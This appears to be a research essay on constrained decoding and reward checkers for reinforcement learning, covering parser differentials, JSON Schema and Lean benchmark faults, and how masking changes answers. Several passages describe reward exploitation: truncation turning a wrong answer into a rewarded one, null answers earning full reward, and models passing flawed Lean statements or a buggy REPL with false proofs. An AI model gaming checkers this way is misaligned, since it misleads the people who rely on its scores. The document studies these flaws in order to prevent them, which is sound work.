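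Escapes also affect length limits. JSON Schema counts the characters in the decoded string, so `\u00f6` has length 1. An engine that counts the written characters would count 6 and could block a correct answer. Some symbols, including most emoji, need two escapes in a row. If a model writes only half of the pair, some parsers reject the text. Others accept it, and the checker may then crash when saving the string.

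Different programs can interpret the same regular expression in a schema differently. Suppose the designer of the rope task requires a string that matches `\d+/\d+`, meaning digits, a slash and more digits. JSON Schema lets a pattern match any part of a string, so "3/4 or 4/3" is valid. An engine that applies the pattern to the whole string would block this response. The designer wanted that, but it makes the engine over-constrained. If the team later changes to an engine that follows the specification, the model can start listing both answers, and a checker that searches for the reference answer would reward the response.

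Writing `^\d+/\d+$` fixes this, because `^` and `$` mark the start and end of the string, but two smaller differences remain. Python's `\d` matches digits from any script, such as the Arabic ٣, while in JavaScript's regex dialect, which JSON Schema recommends, `\d` matches only 0 to 9. Python's `$` also matches just before a final line break. A designer can avoid both problems by writing `[0-9]` instead of `\d` and having the checker match the complete string.

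For string-format keywords such as `date`, the disagreement can go the other way, with the engine enforcing a format that the validator ignores. According to Geng and colleagues, Python's `jsonschema` library does not check formats unless the user turns on format checking.

Finally, the token limit may cut off an output before it is complete. *Lab 12-02 — JSON Schema Constrained, on Real vLLM*, a course exercise, shows one that ends at `{"name": "Captain Redb`, which a strict parser rejects.

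Truncation is more dangerous when the beginning of one valid answer is another valid answer. If the format is a bare fraction and the correct answer is 3/4, truncation can cut a wrong answer of 3/40 down to 3/4 and earn the model the reward. Requiring a closing brace prevents this because the checker can detect that the text is incomplete. The error returns if software repairs unfinished JSON by adding the missing brace.

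Server settings can cause the same problem. Many servers stop generating when a chosen stop string appears and leave that string out of the returned text. If the stop string is `}`, every answer arrives without its closing brace, and a strict checker rejects them all.

### Can a program prove that two parsers agree?

Testing can find disagreements but usually can't show that none remain. A proof would be better, and whether a program can always find one depends on the type of format.

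A program can check whether two finite automata accept the same strings by running both on the same text and tracking the pair of states they are in. If the automata have m and n states, there are at most m × n pairs, so the program can examine every reachable pair. If it finds a pair in which only one automaton accepts, the text that leads there is a counterexample. If it finds none, the automata accept exactly the same strings.

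No program can decide this for all context-free grammars. The proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved undecidable in 1936.

1. Record a program's run as a string that lists the contents of its memory after every step, up to the point where it stops.
2. A string is not a correct record if it begins wrongly, ends before the program stops, or contains two neighbouring steps that do not follow from each other.
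3. A context-free grammar can generate every string with at least one of these faults. To find a bad step, it needs to compare only one pair of neighbours, and a stack can do this if the record writes every second step backwards.
4. This grammar generates all strings exactly when no correct record exists, which means that the program never stops.
5. A general test of equivalence could compare this grammar with a simple one that generates all strings. It would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

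Deterministic pushdown automata fall in between. They have a stack, but never more than one possible move, so each text leads to a single state and a single stack. The search over pairs of states fails because the stacks can grow without limit, but Géraud Sénizergues proved in 1997 that equivalence is still decidable. A program can search through longer and longer strings for a counterexample while also searching through possible proofs that the two automata agree. One of the searches always succeeds eventually, although this could take an impractically long time.

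An unambiguous grammar can still describe a language that no deterministic automaton can recognise. For example, palindromes of even length, such as "abba", have a simple unambiguous grammar, but a deterministic automaton cannot recognise them all because it cannot detect when it has reached the middle. Sassaman and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they write that all unambiguous context-free grammars are deterministic.

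A reward system can also work without equivalence, as long as the checker accepts every string the decoder can write. The checker may accept other strings as well. This weaker condition is called containment. For finite automata, the search over pairs can test it too, but Sassaman and colleagues note that containment is undecidable even for deterministic context-free grammars.

Two parsers that accept the same strings may still extract different values, as with the two readings of "8-3-2". Ali and Smith point to an old result that a program can always decide whether two context-free grammars accept the same strings and give them the same parse trees. Putting brackets around the text that each rule produces makes the tree part of the string. The resulting grammars are deterministic, so their equivalence is decidable.

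Many parsers are handwritten code with no grammar to compare. Ali and Smith found one that searched its input for a keyword using `grep`, a command-line search tool. Designers therefore gain a lot from a flat answer format, such as an option letter or an object with a few fixed fields, because a finite automaton can describe it. A short program can then compare the decoder's automaton with the checker's.

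### Preventing disagreements

The most direct remedy is to generate one parser from the grammar and use it in both the decoder and the checker. Sassaman and colleagues describe a precedent, Dejector, which protected databases from malicious queries. Several similar tools used a different grammar from the database they protected, so an attacker could look for queries that the two parsed differently. Dejector took its grammar and lexer directly from the database, PostgreSQL, but therefore depended on one revision of PostgreSQL's parser.

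The decoder and the reward checker are less likely to disagree if they use the same grammar file, and ideally the same parsing code. Two libraries that build their own parsers from the same file may still interpret it differently. Sharing the code removes that risk but can hide mistakes. If the shared code treats `oneOf` as "or", the decoder and the checker will both accept values that match more than one option, which the schema forbids. An independent validator can still catch such errors.

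Alternatively, the decoder can pass its parse tree to the checker. This avoids problems with server output and with parsing the text a second time, but requires an engine that can export a tree. An engine that keeps several possible parses of a text would also have to choose one, so the grammar has to be unambiguous. The checker can still round a long number when it converts the pieces of the tree into values. The team should also parse the returned text separately, because the model's users will receive the text, not the tree.

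A round-trip test checks that writing a value M as text and reading it back returns M, or D(E(M)) = M. The test program writes each value in every permitted form and runs each form through the engine's mask and then the checker, which should return the original value. The test should include long numbers, escaped characters and different field orders. It should also include forbidden texts, such as objects with repeated names, which both the mask and the checker should reject. Geng and colleagues' test covers only part of this because it writes each value in one form and stops at the mask.

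Differential testing means giving the same texts to several programs and looking for disagreements, as Picard did with masks and Cao and colleagues did with XGrammar and two validators. Nobody needs to know the right result in advance, but the method misses errors that all the programs share. The computer scientist Sergey Bratus told Farrow (2020) that there was not yet an effective way to search for parser differentials with automatically generated input. Ali and Smith report that such searches have since found many differentials in web software, though the searches cannot prove that none are left. A small answer format is easier to cover, and if it allows only a few thousand strings, a team can test all of them.

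A team should also fix the versions of JSON Schema, the engine, tokenizer, server, JSON parser and validator for the whole training run. Otherwise an update during the run could change which answers earn the reward. Fixing the versions doesn't remove existing errors, but it keeps them the same, and the team can repeat its tests before each upgrade. This is harder with a hosted API, whose provider may change the engine without notice.

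None of these measures replaces validation of the finished output. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports that popular constrained-decoding systems covered as little as 50% of real-world schemas. Validating the output and returning the errors to the model raised coverage to 95% across 9,558 schemas, typically adding one to three seconds per schema. In training, a checker can use the validator without the retries. If the decoder is supposed to guarantee valid output and the validator rejects it, the checker should report a software fault and exclude that rollout from the update, since a reward of zero would penalise the model for a disagreement between the decoder and the validator.

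## What must the author of the grammar now get right?

Every reward checker contains decisions about what counts as a right answer. In a lenient checker, these are often buried in parsing code or, if the checker is a language model, in its instructions. The grader prompt in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contains several. If a question has more than one correct answer, any one of them is enough. The grader must ignore formatting mistakes, so "11" matches the reference (11)₆, which is seven written in base 6. If a question asks for yes or no but the reference gives an exact solution, "Yes" is enough.

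With a shared grammar, the author has to make these decisions before the model writes anything. A field for base-6 numbers could be named `base_6_digits` and allow only the digits 0 to 5. Other people can then see the decision and question it. But a mistake in the grammar now limits what the model can write, as well as how the checker reads it.

### Answers that the grammar leaves out

Suppose a team uses the fraction format from the rope task for a set of geometry problems. One problem asks for the side of a square whose diagonal is three metres. The answer is 3/√2, which can't be written as a fraction of whole numbers. The decoder blocks the root sign, so the model writes an approximation such as 212/100. The checker rejects it, and the log records an ordinary wrong answer even though the model solved the problem.

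Running the reference answers through the shared parser would catch this mistake but miss others. If the problem is to find a number whose square is 144 and the reference answer is 12, a grammar without a minus sign accepts 12 but blocks −12, which is also correct. To find such cases, a team can let the model answer some problems without the mask and look for correct answers that the grammar would have blocked.

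Some problems have no solution, such as 2x + 1 = 2x + 3. If the schema requires an integer, the model can only give wrong answers, so it learns nothing from the problem. If the dataset uses 0 as a placeholder for "no solution", training rewards the model for a false answer.

The author can add a value for "no solution" but must use a different one for "cannot answer". "No solution" is a claim about the equation that the checker can mark right or wrong, while "cannot answer" only means that the model has not answered. If both are written as `null`, a model that does not answer gets the full reward on every problem without a solution.

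The author also has to decide how much reward to give for "cannot answer". Suppose a right answer gets 1, a wrong one gets 0 and "cannot answer" gets r. A model with probability p of being right gets p on average by answering, so it does better by giving up only when p is less than r. If r is 0, the model never gains by admitting that it doesn't know. If r is 0.3, a model that solves only 10% of the problems early in training gets more reward by giving up on all of them than by answering them all.

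Sometimes a question does not fit the format. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a benchmark of open problems, systems have to prove or disprove a formal statement. The answer to the Hadwiger–Nelson problem is instead a number, the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart match. The benchmark replaced the problem with three mutually exclusive conjectures. Proving one would settle the original question, but a system could also resolve a conjecture by disproving it, which would leave the other two open and the original question unanswered.

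### Formats that help the model guess

A grammar can also be too narrow, for example if the author writes a separate one for each task and copies the denominator from the reference answer. For the rope task, `[1-3]/4` leaves only three possible answers. It also blocks 4/3, the likely mistake, so a model that divided the wrong way round has to write something else and may end up with the correct answer, 3/4. A list with exactly two places likewise reveals that an equation has two solutions. It is safer to write one grammar for each type of task, without looking at individual reference answers.

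Even a general format affects the chance of guessing. If the format allows k answers and the model picks one at random, it is right with probability 1/k. The chance that at least one of n rollouts is right is 1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ. For eight rollouts, this gives:

| Possible answers | One guess is right | At least one of eight is right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 25% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 10% | 57.0% |
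| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

With four options, most groups contain a lucky guess even if the model cannot solve the problem. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before that guess. Over many problems, sound reasoning still gets more reward than guessing, but the lucky guesses add noise.

Guessing also inflates accuracy. If a model can solve 40% of the problems and guesses among four options on the rest, it scores 40% + 60%/4 = 55% on average. A team should subtract the gain expected from guessing before crediting a higher score to a narrower format.

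### Fields that still need interpretation

A number field needs a unit, which the author can put in the field's name, as in `length_m`. The prompt should also define the field, because a mask restricts what the model writes but does not convey the field's meaning.

Rounding needs its own rule. Cutting a one-metre rope into eight equal pieces makes each piece 0.125 metres long. Rounded to two decimal places, that is 0.13 under the rule most schools teach, but Python's `round` function gives 0.12 because it rounds ties to the nearest even digit. Both answers fit a format with two decimal places.

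The author also has to specify when to round. Two thirds of a metre is 0.67 if the model rounds at the end, but 0.66 if it rounds one third to 0.33 and then doubles it. Asking for a fraction avoids both problems.

A free-text field may contain LaTeX or code, which the shared grammar treats as an arbitrary string. The checker then needs a second parser, and its designer must again choose between lenient and strict reading. In LaTeX, `\frac12` and `\frac{1}{2}` produce the same fraction. Writers can also define new commands, so a program may have to run LaTeX to determine the output.

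For mathematics, the author can instead define a small notation with digits, brackets, `sqrt` and the usual operators, and include its rules in the main grammar. The rules must specify the order of operations, because Excel evaluates `-2^2` as 4, while most mathematicians read it as −4.

A grammar can require code to have valid syntax, but the checker usually has to run the program to see whether it works. So the author must also specify the language version, the function's name, and its inputs and outputs.

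### Choosing the least powerful notation

*The Rule of Least Power* (Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn, 2006) recommends choosing the least powerful language suitable for expressing information, constraints or programs on the Web. A more powerful language can express more, but it is harder to determine what a text written in it does. With a full programming language, you often have to run the program to find out. Simpler languages are also usually easier to secure.

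In a mailing-list reply, Mendelsohn (2012) quotes Kevin Braun's caution that the rule concerns the reuse of information on the Web and isn't a general design principle. The reasoning behind the rule still applies to reward checkers, because the decoder, the checker and the testing tools all have to analyse the same format. It also supports the advice of Sassaman and colleagues to keep formats simple.

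| Notation | Suitable answer | What a program can establish in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Option list | One of four letters | Every possible output, so a team can test them all |
| Regular expression | A date or a fraction | Whether two formats allow the same strings |
| Context-free grammar | A formula with nested brackets | Whether any output is possible, but not always whether two grammars allow the same strings |
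| Full JSON Schema | An object whose fields depend on each other | Whether a particular object is valid, though this can take a long time |

An author should start at the top of the table and move down only when the answers require it. But Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also warn that working around a language that is too limited can add complexity. For example, a regular expression can handle three levels of brackets if the author writes out each level separately. A context-free grammar needs only one rule that refers to itself, which is easier to review.

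A single field can make a format much harder to parse. Sassaman and colleagues advise against length fields, which give the size of a later part of the message. The object `{"count":2,"roots":[3,5]}` has a similar problem, because `count` has to match the number of roots. No context-free grammar can enforce this when the list can be any length. If the model writes a count of 2 and then three roots, the checker needs a rule for which to use. The author can leave out `count` and let the checker count the roots.

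Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn also suggest defining simpler subsets of powerful languages. Their example is JSON, which uses only part of JavaScript's syntax. A grammar's author can likewise use a subset of JSON Schema, because most answer formats need only fixed fields, basic types and lists of permitted values.

### How JSON Schema became hard to analyse

The extra power of newer versions of JSON Schema can make it harder to check whether an object fits a schema. For versions before 2019, this check takes polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the combined size of the schema and the object. Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues (2023) expected to confirm the same for later versions, but *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* proves that validation under the 2020-12 version is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial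 amount of memory. No one knows a polynomial-time method for PSPACE-complete problems.

The cause is a feature called dynamic references. An ordinary reference always leads to the same piece of schema. To resolve a dynamic reference, the validator looks through the schemas it has already visited and uses the first one that defines the required name. This lets an author define a basic tree and later impose stricter rules on every branch.

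Attouche and colleagues proved the result by turning logical formulas into schemas. An example of such a formula is "for every x there is a y such that x and y are both true or both false".

1. Each variable gets two small schemas that define its name. In one, the name stands for a rule that accepts everything, which represents "true". In the other, it stands for a rule that rejects everything, which represents "false".
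2. The validator's route passes through one of the two, and this fixes the variable's value for the rest of that route.
3. "For every x" becomes `allOf`, with one branch for each value, because both have to work.
4. "There is a y" becomes `anyOf`, because one value is enough.
5. The rest of the formula uses dynamic references to x and y, so its result depends on the route.

The finished schema accepts every object if the formula is true and rejects every object if it is false. Its size grows only in proportion to the formula's size, but 30 variables give more than a billion routes. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The construction also implies that there is probably no fast general way to tell whether a schema allows any answer.

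This rarely matters for reward checkers. Validation still takes polynomial time in the size of the object if the schema is fixed, as it usually is in training, or if the number of dynamic references stays below a fixed limit. Attouche and colleagues describe their complexity results as foundational and say practical relevance may appear later. But they also found that many established validators took exponential time on some schemas without dynamic references.

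Unclear rules are a more immediate risk. The official specification is written in prose, and readers had interpreted its new features in several reasonable ways. To settle one detail of dynamic references, Attouche and colleagues had to ask the people who wrote the specification and test widely used validators.

An author can misunderstand even a rule that everyone agrees on. Suppose a schema refers to a shared definition of the required fields `num` and `den`, and adds `"additionalProperties": false` beside the reference to forbid other fields. In the 2020-12 version, this keyword ignores the fields that the shared definition supplies, so it forbids `num` and `den` too, and no answer can be valid. The newer keyword `unevaluatedProperties` takes those fields into account and forbids only the others.

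### Formal proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement. A training system can reward the model whenever the kernel accepts its proof, so the checker does not have to extract an answer or interpret informal notation. The reward can still be wrong if the formal statement differs from the intended problem, or if the surrounding software reports success for a proof the kernel has not accepted.

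Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, document both kinds of failure. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, 398 of them with a mechanical proof that something was wrong. These figures are not error rates, because the versions overlap, and more than half of the 398 came from one benchmark, ProverBench.

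One faulty statement, from the combinatorics problem set CombiBench, concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. It assumed that no natural number smaller than N was a period. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and every sequence matches itself when shifted by 0 places. The assumption therefore contradicted itself, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a model could prove the theorem without solving the problem.

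Lean's arithmetic causes similar errors. With natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, and so does any number divided by zero. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of 7,559 formal statements, describes an ambiguity in the problem `1 / 2 * 2 = ?`. A solver could answer 1 by treating the numbers as fractions, or 0 by treating them as natural numbers, for which 1/2 rounds down to 0. The answer would change the meaning of the question. *Formal Conjectures* prevents this by declaring the type before the solver fills in the answer.

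In November 2025, an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof of a formal version of Erdős Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. When Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked on a Lean forum whether the result was a big deal, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone first had to confirm the formal statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues say that Aristotle exploited a version weaker than the one Erdős intended. *Formal Conjectures* instead mentions an unintended extra hypothesis, which the proof did not use. The two accounts may concern different defects, so the CombiBench case is clearer evidence.

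Sometimes the original question is unclear. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that Aristotle proved one version of a vaguely worded problem, and at first no one knew whether that was the intended version. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the original wording lacked an upper bound, without which the problem was trivial. Lean can check a proof of either version, but people have to decide which one to ask.

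Failures in the checking software are easier to identify. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` command, which searches for a useful next step, could report success without producing a theorem that the kernel had checked. Ammanamanchi and colleagues traced at least three proofs claimed by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug.

*NanoProof* (2026) describes a similar failure in Lean REPL, a program that lets a model build a proof one step at a time. An older version did not check certain steps with the kernel, and the model found 12 incorrect proofs that passed. Lean itself rejected the example that *NanoProof* examined, so this was another parser differential. The developers have since fixed the fault, and *NanoProof* also checks every finished proof directly in Lean.

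The kernel can have faults too. *Formal Conjectures* mentions a bug, since fixed, that allowed false proofs. The kernel offers less to exploit than the whole checking pipeline, but a bug in it can still make a reward based on it wrong.

Faulty problem statements can lower or raise a score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues selected 20 faulty problems that were impossible to prove as written, so both models they tested solved none. After corrections, one model solved three and the other solved two. Weakened statements raise scores because they are easier to prove. In training, a model learns nothing from an impossible statement and is rewarded for proving the wrong thing when a statement is weakened.

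### Is it easier to get a visible specification right?

The case for moving decisions into a grammar is that they are easier to inspect there. Someone can review a ten-line grammar in minutes, test it on strings it should accept or reject, and record every change. Finding the same decisions in a large checker takes much longer.

An answer grammar needs these practices, which *Formal Conjectures* applies to mathematical statements. People who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution. The collection includes 2,144 small test statements, many of which check that definitions behave as expected. Automated provers also try to prove and disprove the statements, and a surprisingly easy success often exposes an error. Corrections go only into the next numbered version, so scores on the old version remain comparable.

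But formalising a question can introduce new errors. Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 unfaithful statements, and in 252 of them the informal wording was accurate and the mistake arose in translation. A later audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not match their sources. Four were impossible to prove, three were weaker than intended, and the other seven differed in minor ways and were at least as hard as the originals.

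Automatic review helps only partly. On 92 problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose for testing, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the labelled errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct, so people still had to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

The objection is therefore right that a grammar moves the specification problem without solving it. A grammar still helps with short answers, because a few tests can reveal a missing minus sign or an unclear rounding rule. It helps less with formal mathematics, where the statement can be as hard to get right as the proof. Most of the benefit is likely to come where the answer is simple enough for a reviewer to work out everything the grammar allows.

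## How does masking change which answer the model gives?

A grammar can permit the right answer and still make a wrong one more likely. Masking keeps the relative probabilities of the allowed tokens at each step, but a complete answer takes several steps. The mask may remove a lot of probability during the steps that produce one answer and none during the steps that produce another.

### The probability of a valid answer

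Let s be a valid output with the tokens s₁ to sₙ, and let p be the model's probability without a mask. At each step t, add up the probabilities of all allowed tokens and call the total mₜ. Rescaling divides the probability of each allowed token by mₜ. The probability of the whole output is the product over all steps:

```
P(s) = [p(s₁) / m₁] × [p(s₂ | s₁) / m₂] × ... × [p(sₙ | s₁ ... sₙ₋₁) / mₙ]
     = p(s) / M(s),   where M(s) = m₁ × m₂ × ... × mₙ
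```

Each mₜ is at most 1, so M(s) is too, and dividing by it can't make p(s) smaller. Masking therefore never lowers the probability of a valid output, and raises it whenever the mask blocks a token the model might have chosen along the way. The extra probability comes from the invalid outputs, which the model can no longer write.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, use this identity to prove that masking cannot reduce accuracy under three conditions:

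- The prompt is the same with and without the mask. Adding an instruction to answer in JSON changes p itself, so the identity says nothing about its effect.
- Any reasoning that the model wrote before the answer is also the same.
- The grammar allows the correct answer, and every answer outside the grammar counts as wrong, even if a person would accept it.

The last condition matters most. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of correct JSON inside a Markdown code fence. If the checker accepts the fence but the grammar forbids it, masking removes answers that would have earned the reward, and the theorem no longer applies. They conclude that the schema must allow every format the evaluation counts as correct. An over-constrained engine can also break this condition without the designer noticing.

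The proof assumes one correct string, but it extends to several, such as 3/4 and 6/8, because none of them loses probability. The result also holds if the decoder always picks the highest-scoring token instead of sampling. If the model would have written a valid answer without the mask, each of that answer's tokens still has the highest score after masking, so the answer stays the same.

If the grammar also restricts the reasoning, it may exclude lines of thought that lead to the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues show that accuracy can then rise or fall, depending on which reasoning the grammar removes.

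A narrower grammar raises the probability of every answer it still allows, because blocking more tokens makes M(s) smaller. Like guessing, this can raise accuracy without the model solving more problems.

### Keeping only the valid free samples

There is another way to get valid outputs. A program can let the model write freely, discard every output that breaks the format, and try again until one fits. If V is the total probability of all valid outputs, this procedure produces a valid output s with probability:

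```
Q(s) = p(s) / V
```

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave that name to the task of sampling from this distribution. The distribution divides every valid output's probability by the same number, which preserves the outputs' relative probabilities. Masking can change them because it divides each output's probability by M(s), which can differ between outputs.

In a hypothetical multiple-choice version of the rope task, the answer must be the single letter A or B. The model's first token is `A` with probability 0.9 and `B` with probability 0.1. After `B`, it always stops, so the answer is valid. After `A`, it stops with probability 0.1 and otherwise writes more text, which the format forbids.

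| Output | Free generation | Masking | Valid free samples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| `A` | 9% | 90% | 47% |
| `B` | 10% | 10% | 53% |
| `A` followed by more text | 81% | 0% | 0% |

With masking, both letters are allowed at the first step, so the model writes `A` 90% of the time. The mask then blocks everything except the end of the output. In the identity, M is 0.1 for A, which gives 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, and 1 for B, whose probability stays at 0.1. If a program instead keeps only the valid free samples, the probabilities 0.09 and 0.10 are both divided by their sum, V = 0.19, so A has a probability of 0.09/0.19, or about 47%.

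To produce the last column directly, a decoder would need the probability that each beginning leads to a valid output. Park and colleagues call this the expected future grammaticality. In the example, it is 0.1 after `A` and 1 after `B`. Grammar-aligned decoding multiplies each token's probability by this value before rescaling. Masking only checks whether a valid ending exists, so it treats 0.1 as if it were 1.

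The exact value is usually too expensive to compute, because it depends on the model's probabilities for every possible continuation.

Park and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a grammar that allows 00000 and any five-digit binary string starting with 1. The prompt asked for a binary string that ends in 1. The language model Mixtral followed this instruction about 90% of the time without the grammar, but only 30% of the time with masking. It often began with 0, after which the mask left 00000 as the only option. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Parser Already Knows* that even a model that picked every digit at random would write 00000 half the time under masking. If the same model sampled without the mask and invalid strings were discarded, 00000 would make up 1 in 17 of the remaining samples.

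### Why a lenient checker can show a loss

Now suppose that B is the right answer and that the forbidden text after `A` always says so. The model might write, "A three-metre rope makes four pieces of 3/4 metre, so the answer is B." Here the letter A is just the first word of a sentence. A lenient checker that understands such sentences gives a very different result from a strict one:

| How the answer is produced | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
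|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 10% | 91% |
| Masking | 10% | 10% |
| Valid free samples only | 53% | 53% |

The theorem holds, because accuracy under a strict checker is 10% with or without the mask. But if the free answers were scored leniently, masking would lower measured accuracy by 81 percentage points. Both findings are correct, and they differ only in whether a right answer in the wrong format counts.

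This reconciles the theorem with some reports of harm. Other reports compare different prompts or require the model to reason inside the format. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the apparent loss in their own experiments to such differences rather than to masking.

The theorem is therefore reassuring for a team that already scores with a strict checker and wants to add a mask, but not for one that wants to replace free answers and a lenient checker with masked answers and a strict one.

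That second team can still put a limit on its loss. Masking moves a total probability of 1 − V, all of it from invalid outputs to valid ones. If the prompt and the checker stay the same, accuracy can't change by more than that, however lenient the checker is. In the example, 1 − V is 0.81, so the loss equals this limit. If 98% of a model's free outputs fit the grammar, masking can change its accuracy by at most two percentage points. A team can estimate V by sampling some outputs without the mask and counting how many parse.

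### A blocked comma

A mask can also change the value of a number. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which the right answer is 89000 and the model would normally write 89,000. The format allows only digits, so the mask blocks the comma, and the model may write 890000 instead.

In an invented example, the model has written `89` and gives the comma a probability of 97%, the token `000` 1% and the token `0000` 2%. The model would favor three zeros after a comma, but the mask blocks the comma. Rescaling keeps the 1-to-2 ratio of the remaining tokens, so 890000 is now twice as likely as 89000.

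A checker that requires plain digits would have rejected 89,000 anyway, so the theorem still holds. But if the checker removes commas, it would have accepted 89,000, and for that checker masking has turned a right answer into one ten times too large.

The designer can let the grammar accept commas between groups of three digits and remove them before the comparison. The format would no longer be canonical, but it would still be unambiguous. A grammar that enforces a canonical form blocks more of what the model would naturally write, which is another reason to convert the answer to that form after decoding.

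### Sampling methods that correct the bias

Rejection sampling, which discards invalid outputs and tries again, is the simplest way to reach the grammar-aligned target. It matches the target exactly but takes 1/V attempts on average. That is about five in the A and B example, and only slightly more than one if the model nearly always follows the format. Complex formats can require too many attempts to be practical. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for SQLite test files, and only 2 of 500 unconstrained outputs fitted the grammar.

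Other methods start from masked outputs and correct their probabilities.

Park and colleagues proposed an adaptive sampling method called ASAp, which starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removed after each prefix it has sampled. In the example, sampling `A` once reveals that only 10% of the probability after `A` leads to a valid answer. ASAp then lowers the weight of `A` from 0.9 to 0.09 and leaves `B` at 0.1, so it has about a 47% chance of choosing `A` in the next sample.

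One sample is enough here because there are only two beginnings, but a realistic grammar has far too many to explore quickly. Park and colleagues proved that ASAp eventually reaches the target, but on some problems it had barely moved closer after 2,000 samples. On the SQLite task, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found that 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from plain masking. ASAp also has to start again for each new prompt, and Özgü and colleagues found it was up to 20 times slower than masking.

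**Markov chain Monte Carlo.** Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generate one masked output, then repeatedly propose a replacement and decide at random whether to accept it. They keep part of the current output and regenerate the rest under the mask, or start again from the beginning. When they regenerate the whole output, the acceptance rule reduces to a comparison of the products defined earlier:

```
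chance of accepting = min(1, M(new) / M(current))
```

In the example, a move from A to B has a ratio of 1/0.1, so the program always accepts it. It accepts a move from B to A only 10% of the time. The probability of ending with A falls from 90% at the start to 82% after one step and 53% after ten, and approaches 47% with more steps.

Every intermediate output is valid, so the program can stop at any time, but each step needs another full or partial generation. In tests on program synthesis and sentence parsing, ten steps with full regeneration reduced the measured divergence from the target to about a fifth of the divergence under masking.

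*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) generates several outputs, called particles, in parallel. Each particle's weight is the product of the allowed probabilities so far, which is M(s) once the output is complete. During generation, the program copies particles with high weights and drops those with low ones, so it spends less computation on unpromising outputs. It can also adjust the weights using tests that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing unfinished code.

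With ten particles in the A and B example, nine start with `A` on average and one with `B`. The nine have a combined weight of 0.9 and the other has a weight of 1, which again gives A a share of 47%. But there is a 35% chance that none of the ten starts with `B`, and reweighting cannot produce that answer if no particle has it. More particles reduce this risk but require more computation. *Sequential Monte Carlo* also does not guarantee better answers. In a comparison in *GrammarRL* (2026), it used ten particles and scored well below ordinary masked decoding on one task.

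Computing the weight takes almost no extra computation, because the decoder already adds up the allowed probabilities when it rescales them. A team that uses plain masking could therefore record M(s) for each answer. A very low value for a short answer suggests that the model would have written something else without the mask, as with the blocked comma.

Özgü and colleagues avoid repeated generation by training a small predictor, SHIM, for each combination of grammar and language model. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs and record which ones parse. SHIM learns to estimate the expected future grammaticality from the parser's position and the candidate token, and the decoder multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. Compared with masking, generation took at most 1.25 times as long, and divergence from the target was four to five times lower on average. The language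 model keeps changing during reinforcement learning, so a team would probably have to retrain SHIM periodically.

Matching the grammar-aligned target does not always improve accuracy. If A were the right answer in the example, masking would be right 90% of the time and the target only 47%. Park and colleagues found mixed effects on the number of correct programs. None of these methods can recover the 81% of free outputs that gave the right answer in a forbidden sentence. For a short answer format, it is usually easier to adjust the prompt or the grammar until most free outputs are valid. Masking then moves little probability, so its results stay close to both free generation and the target.

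## How much accuracy does a required format cost?

The format cost is the accuracy a model loses when it must answer in a required format instead of freely. The prompt that requests the format may change how the model works on the problem, and the mask may then change what it writes. Let F be the model's accuracy in free form, R its accuracy when the prompt requests the format, and M its accuracy when the decoder also enforces it:

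```
format cost = F − M = (F − R) + (R − M)
```

F − R is the accuracy lost by requesting the format, and R − M is the accuracy lost by enforcing it with a mask. Published measurements differ on which loss is larger, and some show no loss.

### The dispute over unequal prompts

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) began the debate with *Let Me Speak Freely?*. They compared models that reasoned freely with models that had to reason inside a format such as JSON. Accuracy fell with the required format on tasks including GSM8K and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several names. They concluded that format restrictions harm reasoning.

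Will Kurt (2024), of .txt, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair because the free and structured runs used different prompts. When he made the prompts comparable, structured output did slightly better. .txt sells structured-generation software, so it had an interest in that result. Geng and colleagues also found that masking raised answer accuracy, by up to about 4%, but some of them develop Guidance, one of the engines they tested.

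### Measuring the request and the mask separately

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four small commercial ones. The tasks were 500 MATH problems, 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and 500 logic puzzles from ZebraLogic. Models had to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with separate parts for reasoning and the answer. A right answer counted even if the output broke the format.

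The table gives the average change from free-form accuracy, in percentage points, with the models' separate thinking mode turned off:

| Model | Free accuracy | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
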